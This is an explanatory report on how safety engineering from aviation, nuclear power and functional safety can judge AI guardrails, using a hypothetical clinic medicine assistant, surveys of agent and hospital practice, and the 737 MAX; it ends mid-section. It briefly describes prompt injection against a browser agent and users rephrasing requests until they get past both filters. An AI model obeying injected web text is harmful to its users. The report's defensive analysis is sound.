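# Safety guardrails for AI in high-stakes settings: what counts as adequate, who checks, and what aviation and automotive safety engineering can offer

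## What a guardrail is and how safety engineers judge one

A guardrail is any technical, procedural or human measure meant to keep a deployed AI system from causing harm. Examples include a filter that blocks certain questions to a chatbot, a rule that keeps a driverless taxi off motorways, and a doctor who must approve an automated recommendation. AI systems now carry passengers, renew prescriptions and act on live computer systems, often with guardrails whose strength nobody has measured. Safety engineering, which developed around aircraft, railways, cars and nuclear plants, has methods for judging safeguards, so it is the natural place to start.

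Suppose a clinic puts an assistant on its website to answer patients' questions about their medicines. The assistant runs on a large language model, which is a *general-purpose model*: its developer built it for many uses, and the clinic's is only one of them. An input filter checks each question and blocks the dangerous ones. An output filter checks each answer before the patient sees it. A pharmacist reviews every conversation that either filter flags, which is a form of *human oversight*, the assignment of a person to watch, approve or correct what a system does. (If the clinic later lets the assistant book appointments and order repeat prescriptions, it will have an *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line.)

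The clinic cannot tell whether these safeguards are adequate by inspecting them alone, even though they would all look fine in a demonstration. It also has to know which harms it is guarding against, how much harm people are prepared to accept, how often each safeguard fails, and how often several fail on the same conversation.

### Harm, hazard and tolerable risk

The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A *hazard* is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. For example, a wrong dose on the assistant's screen is hardly a hazard if a nurse reads it first, but it becomes one when a patient reads it alone at home with the tablets in the cupboard.

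Hazards therefore depend on where a system operates. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that safety has no meaning without a stated environment. They point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. By the same reasoning, safety engineers can't certify the clinic's output filter by itself and can only judge whether the whole service, including the filter, is safe enough for the patients who use it.

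A system is safe enough when its risk is below the *tolerable risk*, the level that society accepts in a given setting. The National Academies committee treats this level as something for engineers, companies, regulators and the public to settle together, and notes that it differs between a commercial aircraft and the same aircraft in military use. Bloomfield and Rushby call it a social and political question about who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. People seem to tolerate deaths on the road that they would not accept in the air, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider deaths caused by an autonomous vehicle a hundredth as tolerable as those in accidents caused by a human driver. They also ask how to weigh a very large number of small harms, such as distress from conversations with a language model, against a single accident at a chemical plant, a question that no formula settles.

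### The eight steps of critical-systems engineering

Bloomfield and Rushby break the engineering of a system such as an autopilot into eight steps. The steps are simplified, and in practice engineers loop back through them, but their order is instructive. The clinic's assistant can serve as the example in place of the autopilot.

1. Describe the environment. For an autopilot this takes in aerodynamics, weather, the crew, and the sensors with their failure rates. For the assistant it takes in the patients, the languages they write in, the other drugs they take, and the hours when no pharmacist is on duty.
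2. State the system requirements: what the system should do, in terms of its effects on the environment, leaving open how it will do it.
3. Carry out a hazard analysis, a search for circumstances in which the environment and the requirements together could lead to harm.
4. Write *safety requirements*. These are limits on what the system may do or how often it may fail, and each one derives from a hazard. They also set the amount of defence in depth, meaning layers of protection that back each other up. In a civil aircraft, for instance, no single fault may bring about a catastrophic failure.
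5. Validate the requirements, which means checking that they eliminate or mitigate every hazard. New hazards turn up here, because safeguards create them. A fire-suppression system can itself fail. An input filter that blocks questions about overdoses will also turn away the patient who has just taken one.
6. Write the specification, which describes how the system will work.
7. Build the system and verify it. Verification asks whether the specification and the finished system satisfy the safety requirements.
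8. Assemble the *safety case*, which Bloomfield and Rushby call an assurance case: a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Someone with authority then reads it and decides whether the system may enter service.

To make the process manageable, engineers often define the conditions in which they can show a system to be safe, then keep it within them. Car makers use the *operational design domain* (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system should work safely, such as dry motorways in daylight. To enforce these limits, engineers can add a *run-time monitor*, a separate, simpler component that watches the system in operation and overrides it when it nears a hazard. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity are enough to guard a nuclear reactor's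 core without a detailed model of what happens inside it.

Monitors are worthwhile when checking a result is easier than producing it. This is true of some of the assistant's work. For example, a short program can compare any dose in an answer with a table of maximum doses. But for much of the rest, checking is not easier. Deciding whether a paragraph of reassurance is dangerous to a particular patient takes about as much medical judgement as writing the paragraph, and a monitor that could do this would no longer be simple.

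According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because verification failed, even though the industry mostly verifies with slow, elementary methods such as code review and testing. The failures trace back to requirements validation. Engineers correctly implemented requirements that were wrong, often because analysts had missed or misjudged a hazard. A clinic that spends its whole safety budget on testing filters leaves nothing for checking its requirements and hazard analysis, where aviation's failures have historically begun.

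### What learned software breaks

That record comes from conventional software, in which programmers write each instruction to meet a specification. In machine learning, a training algorithm instead adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters until the model makes few errors on example data, and nobody writes down how the result should work. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that specification and verification, Steps 6 and 7, become difficult for any such system because both require understanding how the implementation behaves in every circumstance.

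The National Academies committee lists the properties responsible. A learned model's outputs are always approximate, and low error on the training data does not guarantee low error after deployment. The model is untrustworthy on inputs unlike its training data, and existing methods have trouble recognising such inputs. Engineers cannot find these weaknesses by reading the model's parameters. An attacker can also cause large mistakes by making tiny changes to an input. In the committee's example, a model identifies a school bus as an ostrich after changes to the image that a person would not notice.

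The committee also compares the 5 percent error rate considered excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers expect of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, because a misnamed photograph is not a dangerous failure and the two rates measure different things. But the gap is more than seven orders of magnitude, so the committee's conclusion that statistical learning alone will not close it holds even if the rates are only roughly comparable.

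General-purpose models bring a separate difficulty because their developer knows a good deal about the model but not the environment in which it will be used. The first five steps, from describing the surroundings to validating the requirements, therefore fall to whoever builds the application, which for the medicine assistant is the clinic. The clinic knows its patients, but it has probably never carried out a hazard analysis of software and cannot see inside the model. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers work through a set of representative applications in detail and ask which general claims about a model would most help the people building on it. They found no mention of compensating for a weakly assured component with a strongly assured one in the company and government safety frameworks they examined in 2024. The frameworks relied on *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke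 bad behaviour, and on further training of the model, an arrangement that Bloomfield and Rushby liken to a fox guarding a henhouse.

### The trouble with the word, and a ranking to replace it

Some safety engineers would like to drop the term "guardrail". In the University of York's *AI Guardrails* (2024), John McDermid, Kester Clegg, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli argue that the metaphor is too simple and misleads people about how the risks of AI are controlled, especially those of general-purpose models. In *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* (2026), staff at the digital agency dxw set out the case against the term: a barrier on a cliff road is solid and behaves predictably, and when it gives way you can usually see the damage and where it failed. A filter that lets a harmful answer through leaves no such visible damage. The word does help clients understand that some protection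 is necessary, however. It is also too common to avoid, and it does little harm as long as nobody takes it as a claim about how strong the protection is.

McDermid and his colleagues draw on a *hierarchy of controls* from safety engineering, which ranks safeguards by strength. The form long familiar from workplace safety has five steps, and the clinic could act at any of them.

- Elimination removes the hazard. The clinic decides that the assistant will not discuss doses at all.
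- Substitution swaps the hazardous thing for a less hazardous one. The assistant retrieves passages from approved patient leaflets and no longer composes its own answers.
- Engineering controls put a mechanism between the hazard and the person. The dose table in a run-time monitor is one.
- Administrative controls change what people do, through rules, training, warnings and review. The pharmacist belongs here.
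- Personal protective equipment shields the person once everything else has failed. Software has no hard hat, so the translation is strained, but an emergency number beside every answer comes close.

The ranking puts engineered prevention above human vigilance because people tire, get busy and arrive late. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has the same preference. Under the 2026 draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, critical safety functions on power reactors should need no human action for roughly the first 30 minutes after a fault, unless the operator can justify an exception. The ranking is a default, though, and a badly built mechanism can be worse than a good pharmacist. The clinic's filters look like engineering controls, but if they are learned models, they have all the problems described in the previous section, and their place in the ranking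 is little evidence of how well they work.

Controls across the five steps can also be divided into extrinsic and intrinsic. *Extrinsic* controls sit outside the model: filters, monitors, limits on access, and people. *Intrinsic* controls alter the model itself, for example through the choice of training data or fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples so that the model refuses certain requests. An intrinsic control is present in every application that uses the model, which is convenient for a clinic without engineers, but nobody can remove it and test it separately from the model. An extrinsic control can be small, separate and testable, but the application's builder has to install it and may forget.

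### Putting a number on a safeguard

Engineers in functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, grade safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from SIL 1, the least strict, to SIL 4. The scheme is based on IEC 61508, the general international standard. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown or a filter, engineers measure the probability of failure on demand, which is the fraction of demands on which the function fails to act. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the range for each level.

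| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Functions that operate continuously have a parallel scale in failures per hour, and the targets for aircraft belong to that kind.

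The clinic finds the level it needs by comparing the risk without safeguards to the tolerable risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model alone would give patients 2,000 dangerous answers a year, and that the clinic and its regulator agree to tolerate one a year. The filters together may then miss no more than 1 dangerous answer in 2,000, which falls within SIL 3.

A low miss rate is not enough to qualify for the grade. The National Academies committee notes that a higher level normally also requires more redundancy, harsher testing and tighter limits on design and operation. Regulators are wary of reliability figures even for conventional software. In guidance to its inspectors, ONR describes computer-based safety systems as "inherently complex and not amenable to traditional methods of reliability assessment", and wants several separate lines of evidence. The bands are still useful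 to the clinic because, to use them, it must state how many misses it can tolerate.

### Why two filters are not twice as good

Suppose each filter, tested alone, misses 1 dangerous case in 100. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one filter doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, the probability that both miss the same case is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Of the 2,000 dangerous answers a year, an average of 0.2 would reach a patient, well within the clinic's limit.

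The weak point of using several safeguards is that they may not fail independently. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several safeguards at once for one shared reason. In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several items failed together. He notes that looking for coupling factors amounts to looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, procedures or maintenance staff.

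The most widely used way to put this into arithmetic is the beta-factor model. It splits each item's failures into an independent part and a part that comes from shared causes, and β is the fraction that is shared. Carried over from equipment failures to the clinic's filters, with β at one tenth, each filter has an independent miss rate of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and a shared cause defeats both filters with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Both miss with probability

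(0.009)² + 0.001 = 0.000081 + 0.001 = 0.001081,

which is about 1 in 900. Nine tenths of each filter's misses are still independent, and the pair is more than ten times worse than the simple multiplication promised. Nearly all of the remaining risk is in the shared term.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both filters miss | Dangerous answers reaching patients per year |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 |
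| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 | 0.4 |
| 5% | about 1 in 1,700 | 1.2 |
| 10% | about 1 in 900 | 2.2 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 | 10 |
| all | 1 in 100 | 20 |

The clinic stays within its limit of one a year only while shared causes account for less than about 4 percent of the misses. With β still at a tenth, adding a third filter of the same kind only lowers the combined figure from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 1,000, because the shared cause makes all three fail. ONR likewise says of reactors that the possibility of a common cause limits overall reliability, however many redundant channels the designer adds. Its remedy is diversity in design and operation, along with physical separation.

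Rausand describes a checklist in IEC 61508 for estimating β, with about 40 questions on matters such as separation, diversity and staff training. It gives values between 0.5 and 5 percent for the logic units of a protective system and between 1 and 10 percent for its sensors and final elements. Those ranges are for industrial equipment that engineers have deliberately kept separate, so they can't be used to estimate β for a pair of text filters that may have learned from much the same data. The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables either every item or none. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that diverse components almost certainly improve reliability, but that it is very hard to show by how much in any particular system.

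Suppose the clinic saves money by using the same language model to filter its own output, with an instruction to judge whether each answer is safe. Almost every coupling factor is then present. If the training data contained a wrong maximum dose for some drug, the model will tend to write the wrong dose and then pass it when acting as the filter. In the worst case, the filter misses every dangerous answer the model writes, and all 2,000 go through. The actual result is probably better, because judging an answer is a different task from writing one, and a fresh look does catch some mistakes. But the clinic needs to measure the filter's miss rate on answers that this model gets wrong, because the rate on dangerous answers collected elsewhere can be very different.

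The pharmacist sees only the conversations that a filter has flagged, so she adds no protection when both filters miss a problem. Rausand would class this as a functional dependency, in which one component relies on another for its input. To make her an independent layer, the clinic would also have to show her a random sample of unflagged conversations, and even then she would catch only missed problems that fell within the sample.

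Deliberate misuse makes matters even worse because, unlike equipment failures, it can be aimed at both filters at once. A determined user can try one phrasing after another until something gets past both, then post it online for others to copy.

### How much testing is enough

The clinic cannot calculate the combined miss rate with any confidence, but it could measure it by running a set of dangerous cases through both filters and counting how many get past both. If none do, how many cases must it have tried to trust that result?

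If a guardrail's true miss rate is p, the chance that it handles n independent cases without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. That chance is 5 percent when np = ln 20, or about 3. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below p therefore takes about 3/p trials without a miss, a result known as the *rule of three*. If the rate were p or higher, a run of that length would have no misses at most one time in twenty.

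Showing that a single filter misses fewer than 1 in 100 takes about 300 test cases with no misses. The clinic's requirement of 1 in 2,000 takes 6,000, and 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. If one miss occurs, the test can continue, but it needs about 4.7/p cases in total, where p is the maximum miss rate allowed, or some 9,500 for the clinic's requirement. Multiplying the miss rates of two filters is appealing because it takes far less testing. Testing each filter separately on 300 cases appears to show a combined miss rate of 1 in 10,000, using 29,400 fewer cases than testing the pair together. But this calculation assumes that the filters fail independently, and nothing in the two small tests supports that assumption.

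The rule applies to the number of demands, which here means dangerous cases, not conversations. If the clinic chose to learn from live use, at 2,000 dangerous cases a year it would need three years without a miss. Patients would be the test subjects, and the clinic would need a reliable way to notice misses. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours, as in aviation, would take three billion hours without a failure.

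It also rests on assumptions that are easy to break. The cases must be independent, so 6,000 rewordings of the same 50 questions count for little more than 50. They must come from the same mix of situations as in actual use, which is hard to arrange for ordinary patients and close to meaningless for attackers, who choose their inputs deliberately. Whoever scores the results must be able to recognise a dangerous answer. And if the developers fix a miss and rerun the same cases, a clean result shows only that they fixed those cases.

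Finally, a miss rate applies only to the system that was tested. If the supplier replaces the model or the clinic rewrites the filter's instructions, the count of trials restarts from zero unless someone can argue in detail that the change could not matter. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby include configuration management, the record of which version of everything is in service and which evidence belongs to it, among the minimal conditions for trusting any system. Keeping that record is one job of a *safety management system*, an organisation's audited processes for finding, controlling and tracking risk over a product's life.

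A change of use also makes the count of failure-free trials invalid, even if the software stays the same. ONR asks that any reliability claim take account of novelty and of operating experience relevant to the proposed environment. If the clinic moves its assistant to a children's ward, where doses depend on body weight, 6,000 failure-free trials on questions from adults are not evidence that it meets the required failure rate of 1 in 2,000 there.

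## Why deployment practice lags behind capability

The clinic in the previous section had to analyse its hazards, agree how many misses it could tolerate and run thousands of dangerous cases through its filters. Many real organisations fall short even on the much easier questions that researchers ask in surveys, such as whether a hospital has checked its models for accuracy or whether a developer has published any safety results.

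### How quickly AI systems have spread

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. To qualify, an agent had to accept a goal without step-by-step instructions, choose its own tools and be able to change things on a computer. Developers had released or added major agent features to 24 of the 30 within the previous two years.

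The researchers grade autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. Browser agents, which click and type on web pages for the user, were at levels 4 and 5. Business agents often ran at levels 3 to 5 once a company had set them up. An incoming email could start one, which then worked without human involvement.

Hospitals have moved quickly too. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5 percent of hospitals used generative AI, the kind that writes new text, inside their electronic health records in 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026), by the same researchers, put the 2025 figure at 61 percent, or 77 percent counting tools outside the record. About a third of hospitals had a chatbot for patients,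 like the clinic's.

The near-doubling should be read with some caution because, between the same two surveys, the share of hospitals using *predictive* AI inside the record (models that score risks such as a patient's readmission) apparently fell from 71 to 57 percent. That many hospitals are unlikely to have stopped using these models in a year, so a change in the questions or the counting probably explains some of the change in both figures.

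These numbers measure how much work people hand to AI, which only indirectly indicates what it can do. An agent at level 5 may do its job badly. For judging safeguards, though, the amount of work handed over matters more than a top laboratory score.

### What agent developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 items of information on each of 30 agents, including eight items about safety. Of the 240 safety entries, 135 (56 percent) were empty, compared with about 8 percent of the non-safety entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents, no information on third-party testing for 23, and no documented guardrails for nine.

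Only four agents had their own system card, a published account of the developer's tests and the risks it found. Most chat agents relied on documents about the underlying model, but an agent's tools, memory and planning can cause harm that testing the model alone would miss. Business platforms treated safety mainly as compliance and data security. Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, worked at levels 4 to 5, and the researchers found no safety evaluation specific to it. Security researchers had shown in 2025 that text on a malicious web page could act as a command to Comet, an attack called *prompt injection*.

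The researchers read public documents and wrote to developers but ran no tests themselves, so an empty entry doesn't prove that a developer skipped the work. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some firms may well have thorough results they haven't published, but a clinic choosing an agent can't use those results in its safety case.

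### What hospitals check

The best figures on buyers come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). It uses a survey sent to the head of every US hospital between April and September 2024, with a request that the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT answer it. About half of the non-federal acute care hospitals replied. Those using predictive AI reported the following checks.

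| Check | Any models | All or most models | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The first column includes a hospital with twenty models even if it checked only one. Everson and colleagues, who used the same survey with a slightly different base, found that 47 percent of hospitals carried out all three checks on most or all of their models, while 33 percent did none of the three on most of their models. The hospitals also reported on their own checks, and nobody inspected the quality of those checks.

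The share of hospitals checking all or most of their models for bias rose from 44 to 57 percent in a year. But in 2024, 61 percent of hospitals that did only one of the three checks thoroughly already used generative AI, compared with 40 percent of those that did all three. Skill at checking risk scores may not carry over to generative tools, since the science of validating them is still emerging, according to Everson and colleagues.

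People usually give four reasons for the lag: models change faster than anyone can write standards, engineers lack specifications and failure data for learned software, competition rewards early release, and each party assumes that another has done the checking. The figures support some of these reasons better than others.

### Standards and the pace of change

The timing of AI standards in American health care is consistent with the complaint that standards are slow. According to HIT Consultant (2026), the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued initial guidance in 2025 and launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI in June 2026. By then, most hospitals already had generative AI.

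Predictive models, however, have been used in health care for decades. Hospitals can compare a model's predictions with their own patients' outcomes without a new standard, yet fewer than half consistently did all three checks. Engineers of learned systems also have some guidance. The National Academies committee points to UL 4600, a standard for building safety cases for autonomous products, and to a 2024 international technical report on functional safety and AI.

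Rapid change seriously weakens the evidence for a model's safety. The clinic sees about 2,000 dangerous cases a year. If its supplier replaces the model every six months, each version handles about 1,000, and even a perfect record over 1,000 cases shows only that the miss rate is probably below 1 in 330, when the clinic needed 1 in 2,000. The clinic can rerun a prepared set of test cases on each new version fairly quickly, so the problem is worst for evidence from live use. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index let the user pick among models from different providers, which multiplies the number of versions to test.

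Software that changes constantly can still be dependable. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, give the example of *site reliability engineering*, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy, and the title plays on Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars.) Engineers and managers agree on an *error budget*, the amount of failure they will accept. When a service has used up its budget, they postpone new features. Managers can usually override the rule, but the process is deliberately difficult and requires a written post-mortem. This works partly because downtime hurts the company itself, as Kroll and colleagues admit, whereas a wrong drug dose hurts the patient.

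### Missing specifications and failure data

The National Academies committee explains that training examples take the place of a written specification for a learned component, and that they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. The component can also learn the wrong pattern from them, as when a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

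The usual defence is a *novelty detector*, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Specifying one is difficult because engineers need novel inputs to test it, but once they have collected some, they will normally want to train the model on them, which makes them no longer novel. They can hold a few back and measure how many the detector misses, but the result is only reliable if those inputs resemble the novel ones the system will meet in use. The committee says nobody can check this before deployment. The component that decides whether a system is still inside its operational design domain has much the same weakness, because it too may be a learned model.

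The committee proposes working from a catalogue of scenarios. For the clinic, these might include a child's dose, a pregnant patient and a suspected overdose. Each scenario would have its own accuracy target, strictest where an error would do the most harm. A separate team would write its own data requirements and collect its own test data. If several teams draft requirements independently and agree, that is some evidence that the requirements are right. The committee also asks for research on tools for specifying training data, better tests for false cues like the snow, and calibrated uncertainty, so that predictions made with 99 percent confidence are right 99 percent of the time.

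Other researchers describe the same gap. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop organised by Rajeev Alur at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that testing gives no formal guarantees and that mathematical verification doesn't scale to large models. Run-time monitors are also limited, because during operation there is often no correct answer to compare the output with.

A developer who declines to promise a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 may therefore just be honest. But every developer lacks the same science, so that can't explain why some disclose much more than others. Staufer and colleagues found information on all eight safety items for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but on only one for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus.

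### Competition and the rush to release

Kroll and colleagues look for the explanation in organisations. They draw six lessons from past disasters that they think AI developers have yet to learn: firms misjudge risk, reward growth over safety, work in a constant rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators and users.

Two of their cases show how pressure can undermine safety checks. At Chernobyl, managers delayed a planned safety test far into the night so that the reactor could keep supplying factories trying to meet end-of-quarter quotas. The late shift then faced a hazard it didn't recognise. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. Staff responded by changing the assumptions in the risk model, and the bank collapsed about two and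 a half years later. Surveys that count checks may not show how organisations responded to the results.

These cases are suggestive evidence about AI at best. They are all disasters, so they can't show how many rushed projects ended well. *Science of Safe AI* makes the commercial argument more directly, claiming that industry gives safety a lower priority because its value is hard to turn into money. It offers no data for this claim, which it uses to argue for public funding of academic research, and its participants have an interest in that funding.

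The Index gives the argument some support, since nine agents had published capability benchmarks and only five had published internal safety results. Yet the most thorough safety reporting came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, which all face competition. In 2024, 6.5 percent of for-profit hospitals used generative AI in their records, compared with 41 percent of non-profits, although half of the for-profits planned to do so within a year. Competition may well shorten testing inside companies, but these figures don't show that it does.

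### Who was supposed to check

Often one firm trains an agent's model, another builds the platform, and a customer sets up the agent and connects it to its own data. The agent-building platforms Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer guardrails as optional modules, with little information about built-in protection. Staufer and colleagues describe the result at HubSpot, a business software company, where the platform cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model. Almost all of the 30 agents also run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a fault in one of those models could affect many products at once, an industry-wide common-cause failure.

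Of the 18 percent of hospitals that did not report checking accuracy (last column of the table), nearly all answered "don't know". Only about 3 percent said no. The respondent was supposed to be the person who knew most about the hospital's IT. That person may have had no reason to know, since IT staff were responsible for evaluating models at only 41 percent of hospitals. Still, a hospital is in a weak position when a model goes wrong if its best-informed person can't say whether anyone tested it.

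Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluation, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors all check the same models. But shared accountability could equally mean that each body leaves the work to the others, and the survey doesn't show which is true. Hospitals using the market-leading records vendor were more likely to test models locally, which is evidence against the idea that buyers simply trust a big supplier. These hospitals may also have had more staff to do the testing.

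When nobody has settled who checks an AI system, blame tends to fall on the last person involved. Kroll and colleagues call this a *moral crumple zone*, a term they take from the researcher Madeleine Elish. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver was there to step in if the automation failed, a job people do badly because their attention drifts when they aren't actively driving.

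Of the four reasons, unclear responsibility seems the best supported by these surveys, though the evidence is circumstantial. It is also the easiest to fix, because a hospital can name someone responsible for each model this month, long before anyone works out how to specify a learned component.

### The case for learning from release

There is a serious argument that the lag is partly unavoidable, and even useful, because people learn which safeguards a system needs by releasing it in stages to real users, and because delaying release also harms people. The best technical support for this argument comes from the National Academies committee. If nobody can check certain assumptions before deployment, some of the checking has to happen afterwards. The committee says that systems that work in the open world need an outer loop in which engineers detect novelties, collect data on them and retrain.

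The committee also warns that setting tolerable risk too low can hold back innovation, and recalls that the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than air passengers do today. Chang and colleagues cite studies in which AI improved early detection of disease and reduced readmissions. In 2024, 86 percent of hospitals in a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37 percent of independent hospitals. If these benefits are real, delay is depriving patients of them at the independent hospitals that don't use it.

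Relying on a release to show that a system is safe is a problem when a single failure can kill. Suppose society will accept one death in 10,000 uses. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit takes 30,000 uses without a death. A system exactly at the limit would cause three deaths, on average, over those 30,000 uses. A stricter limit doesn't lower that average, because for any limit p the test takes 3/p uses, and 3/p × p = 3. A system ten times safer than required would cause 0.3 deaths on average, but somebody would need good reason to believe in that margin before the release began.

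Staged release can therefore be defended in such settings only if most of the learning comes from near misses rather than deaths. Near misses would have to be much more common than fatal errors, and people would have to notice and report them, which is why aviation and medicine protect those who report. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 12 offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a usage limit.

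Someone must also be able to stop the system, and the conditions for stopping it must be agreed beforehand, as with an error budget. Four of the agents act autonomously with no documented way to stop them. The early users also need to resemble the later ones. A medical imaging model trained at a university hospital often makes more errors on veterans or rural patients, so a successful first stage in a city is weak evidence that the second will succeed. The people exposed to the risk should have some say in whether they take it. A patient who reads a wrong dose at home may not know that she is part of a trial, unlike the Wright brothers, who flew their own aeroplane.

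The clinic could avoid much of this by running its assistant silently at first. Pharmacists would answer patients' questions, and the clinic would compare the assistant's unseen answers with theirs. It would learn from live use without exposing anyone to a wrong dose. Silent running mostly tests opening questions, though, because a patient's second question depends on the answer to the first. To test whole conversations, a pharmacist would have to approve every answer before it went out and stay alert through thousands of good ones.

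## The Boeing 737 MAX: how aircraft certification works and how it failed

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, a faulty sensor caused a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. The crashes show what aviation's process for approving a system achieves and what it can miss. They are not evidence about learned models, because MCAS was conventional software whose rules were written by programmers. As with the clinic's pharmacist, safety depended heavily on people whom the designers expected to notice a problem and react in time.

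### Severity, rates and software levels

An aircraft maker lists the ways each function could go wrong, including working when it shouldn't, and grades each of these *failure conditions* by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, reviews the grades. Each grade sets a maximum failure rate and determines how rigorously programmers must develop any software involved.

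| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, noticeably more work | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |

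The software levels and objectives come from DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, which the FAA accepts as a way to show compliance. One objective is that developers can trace the code back to written requirements. At level A, someone independent of the developer must confirm 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with 5 of the 62 at level C.

Testing also becomes more thorough. Suppose a function acts only when the autopilot is off, the flaps are up and a sensor shows the nose too high. At level C, testers must run every statement in the program at least once. At level A, they must also show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own. Four tests are enough, one with all three conditions true and three that each make a different condition false, but none of them would reveal that the sensor was wrong.

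Catastrophic conditions have to meet a further rule: no single fault may cause one, however unlikely that fault is.

### Why nobody can test to one in a billion

Regulators grounded nearly 400 MAX aircraft in 2019. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would take about 2,500 years to accumulate the three billion failure-free hours needed, by the rule of three, to demonstrate the strictest failure rate.

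Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the design. Suppose a sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 hours, and a function acts only when two such sensors agree. If they fail independently, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if even 1 percent of the failures have a common cause, both will be wrong about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the rate allowed for a catastrophic condition. Engineers can't do this calculation for software. DO-178C prescribes development and verification work but attaches no failure rate to the result, so confidence in the code comes from that work and from aviation's good record with software developed this way.

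All of this depends on choosing the right severity grade. In the fleet of 400, a condition graded "major" could occur up to 12 times a year and still be within its limit, while one graded "catastrophic" could occur only about once in 800 years. An engineer who grades a catastrophic condition as major allows a rate 10,000 times too high, and the single-fault rule no longer applies.

### What MCAS did

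In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to a more fuel-efficient Airbus and thought it had no time to develop a new aircraft. It chose instead to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The 737 sits low, so engineers mounted the engines higher and further forward. At a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, this tended to make the nose rise further, which could lead to a stall. In one test manoeuvre, the pilots also felt the control column slacken where FAA rules require a smooth force.

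Boeing's remedy was MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, describes how it worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS acted when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack passed a threshold. The pilot could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds later, it acted again. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

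Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds. In March 2016 it extended the function to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect, and raised the maximum movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and Boeing did not change the hazard rating.

### The pilot in the safety assessment

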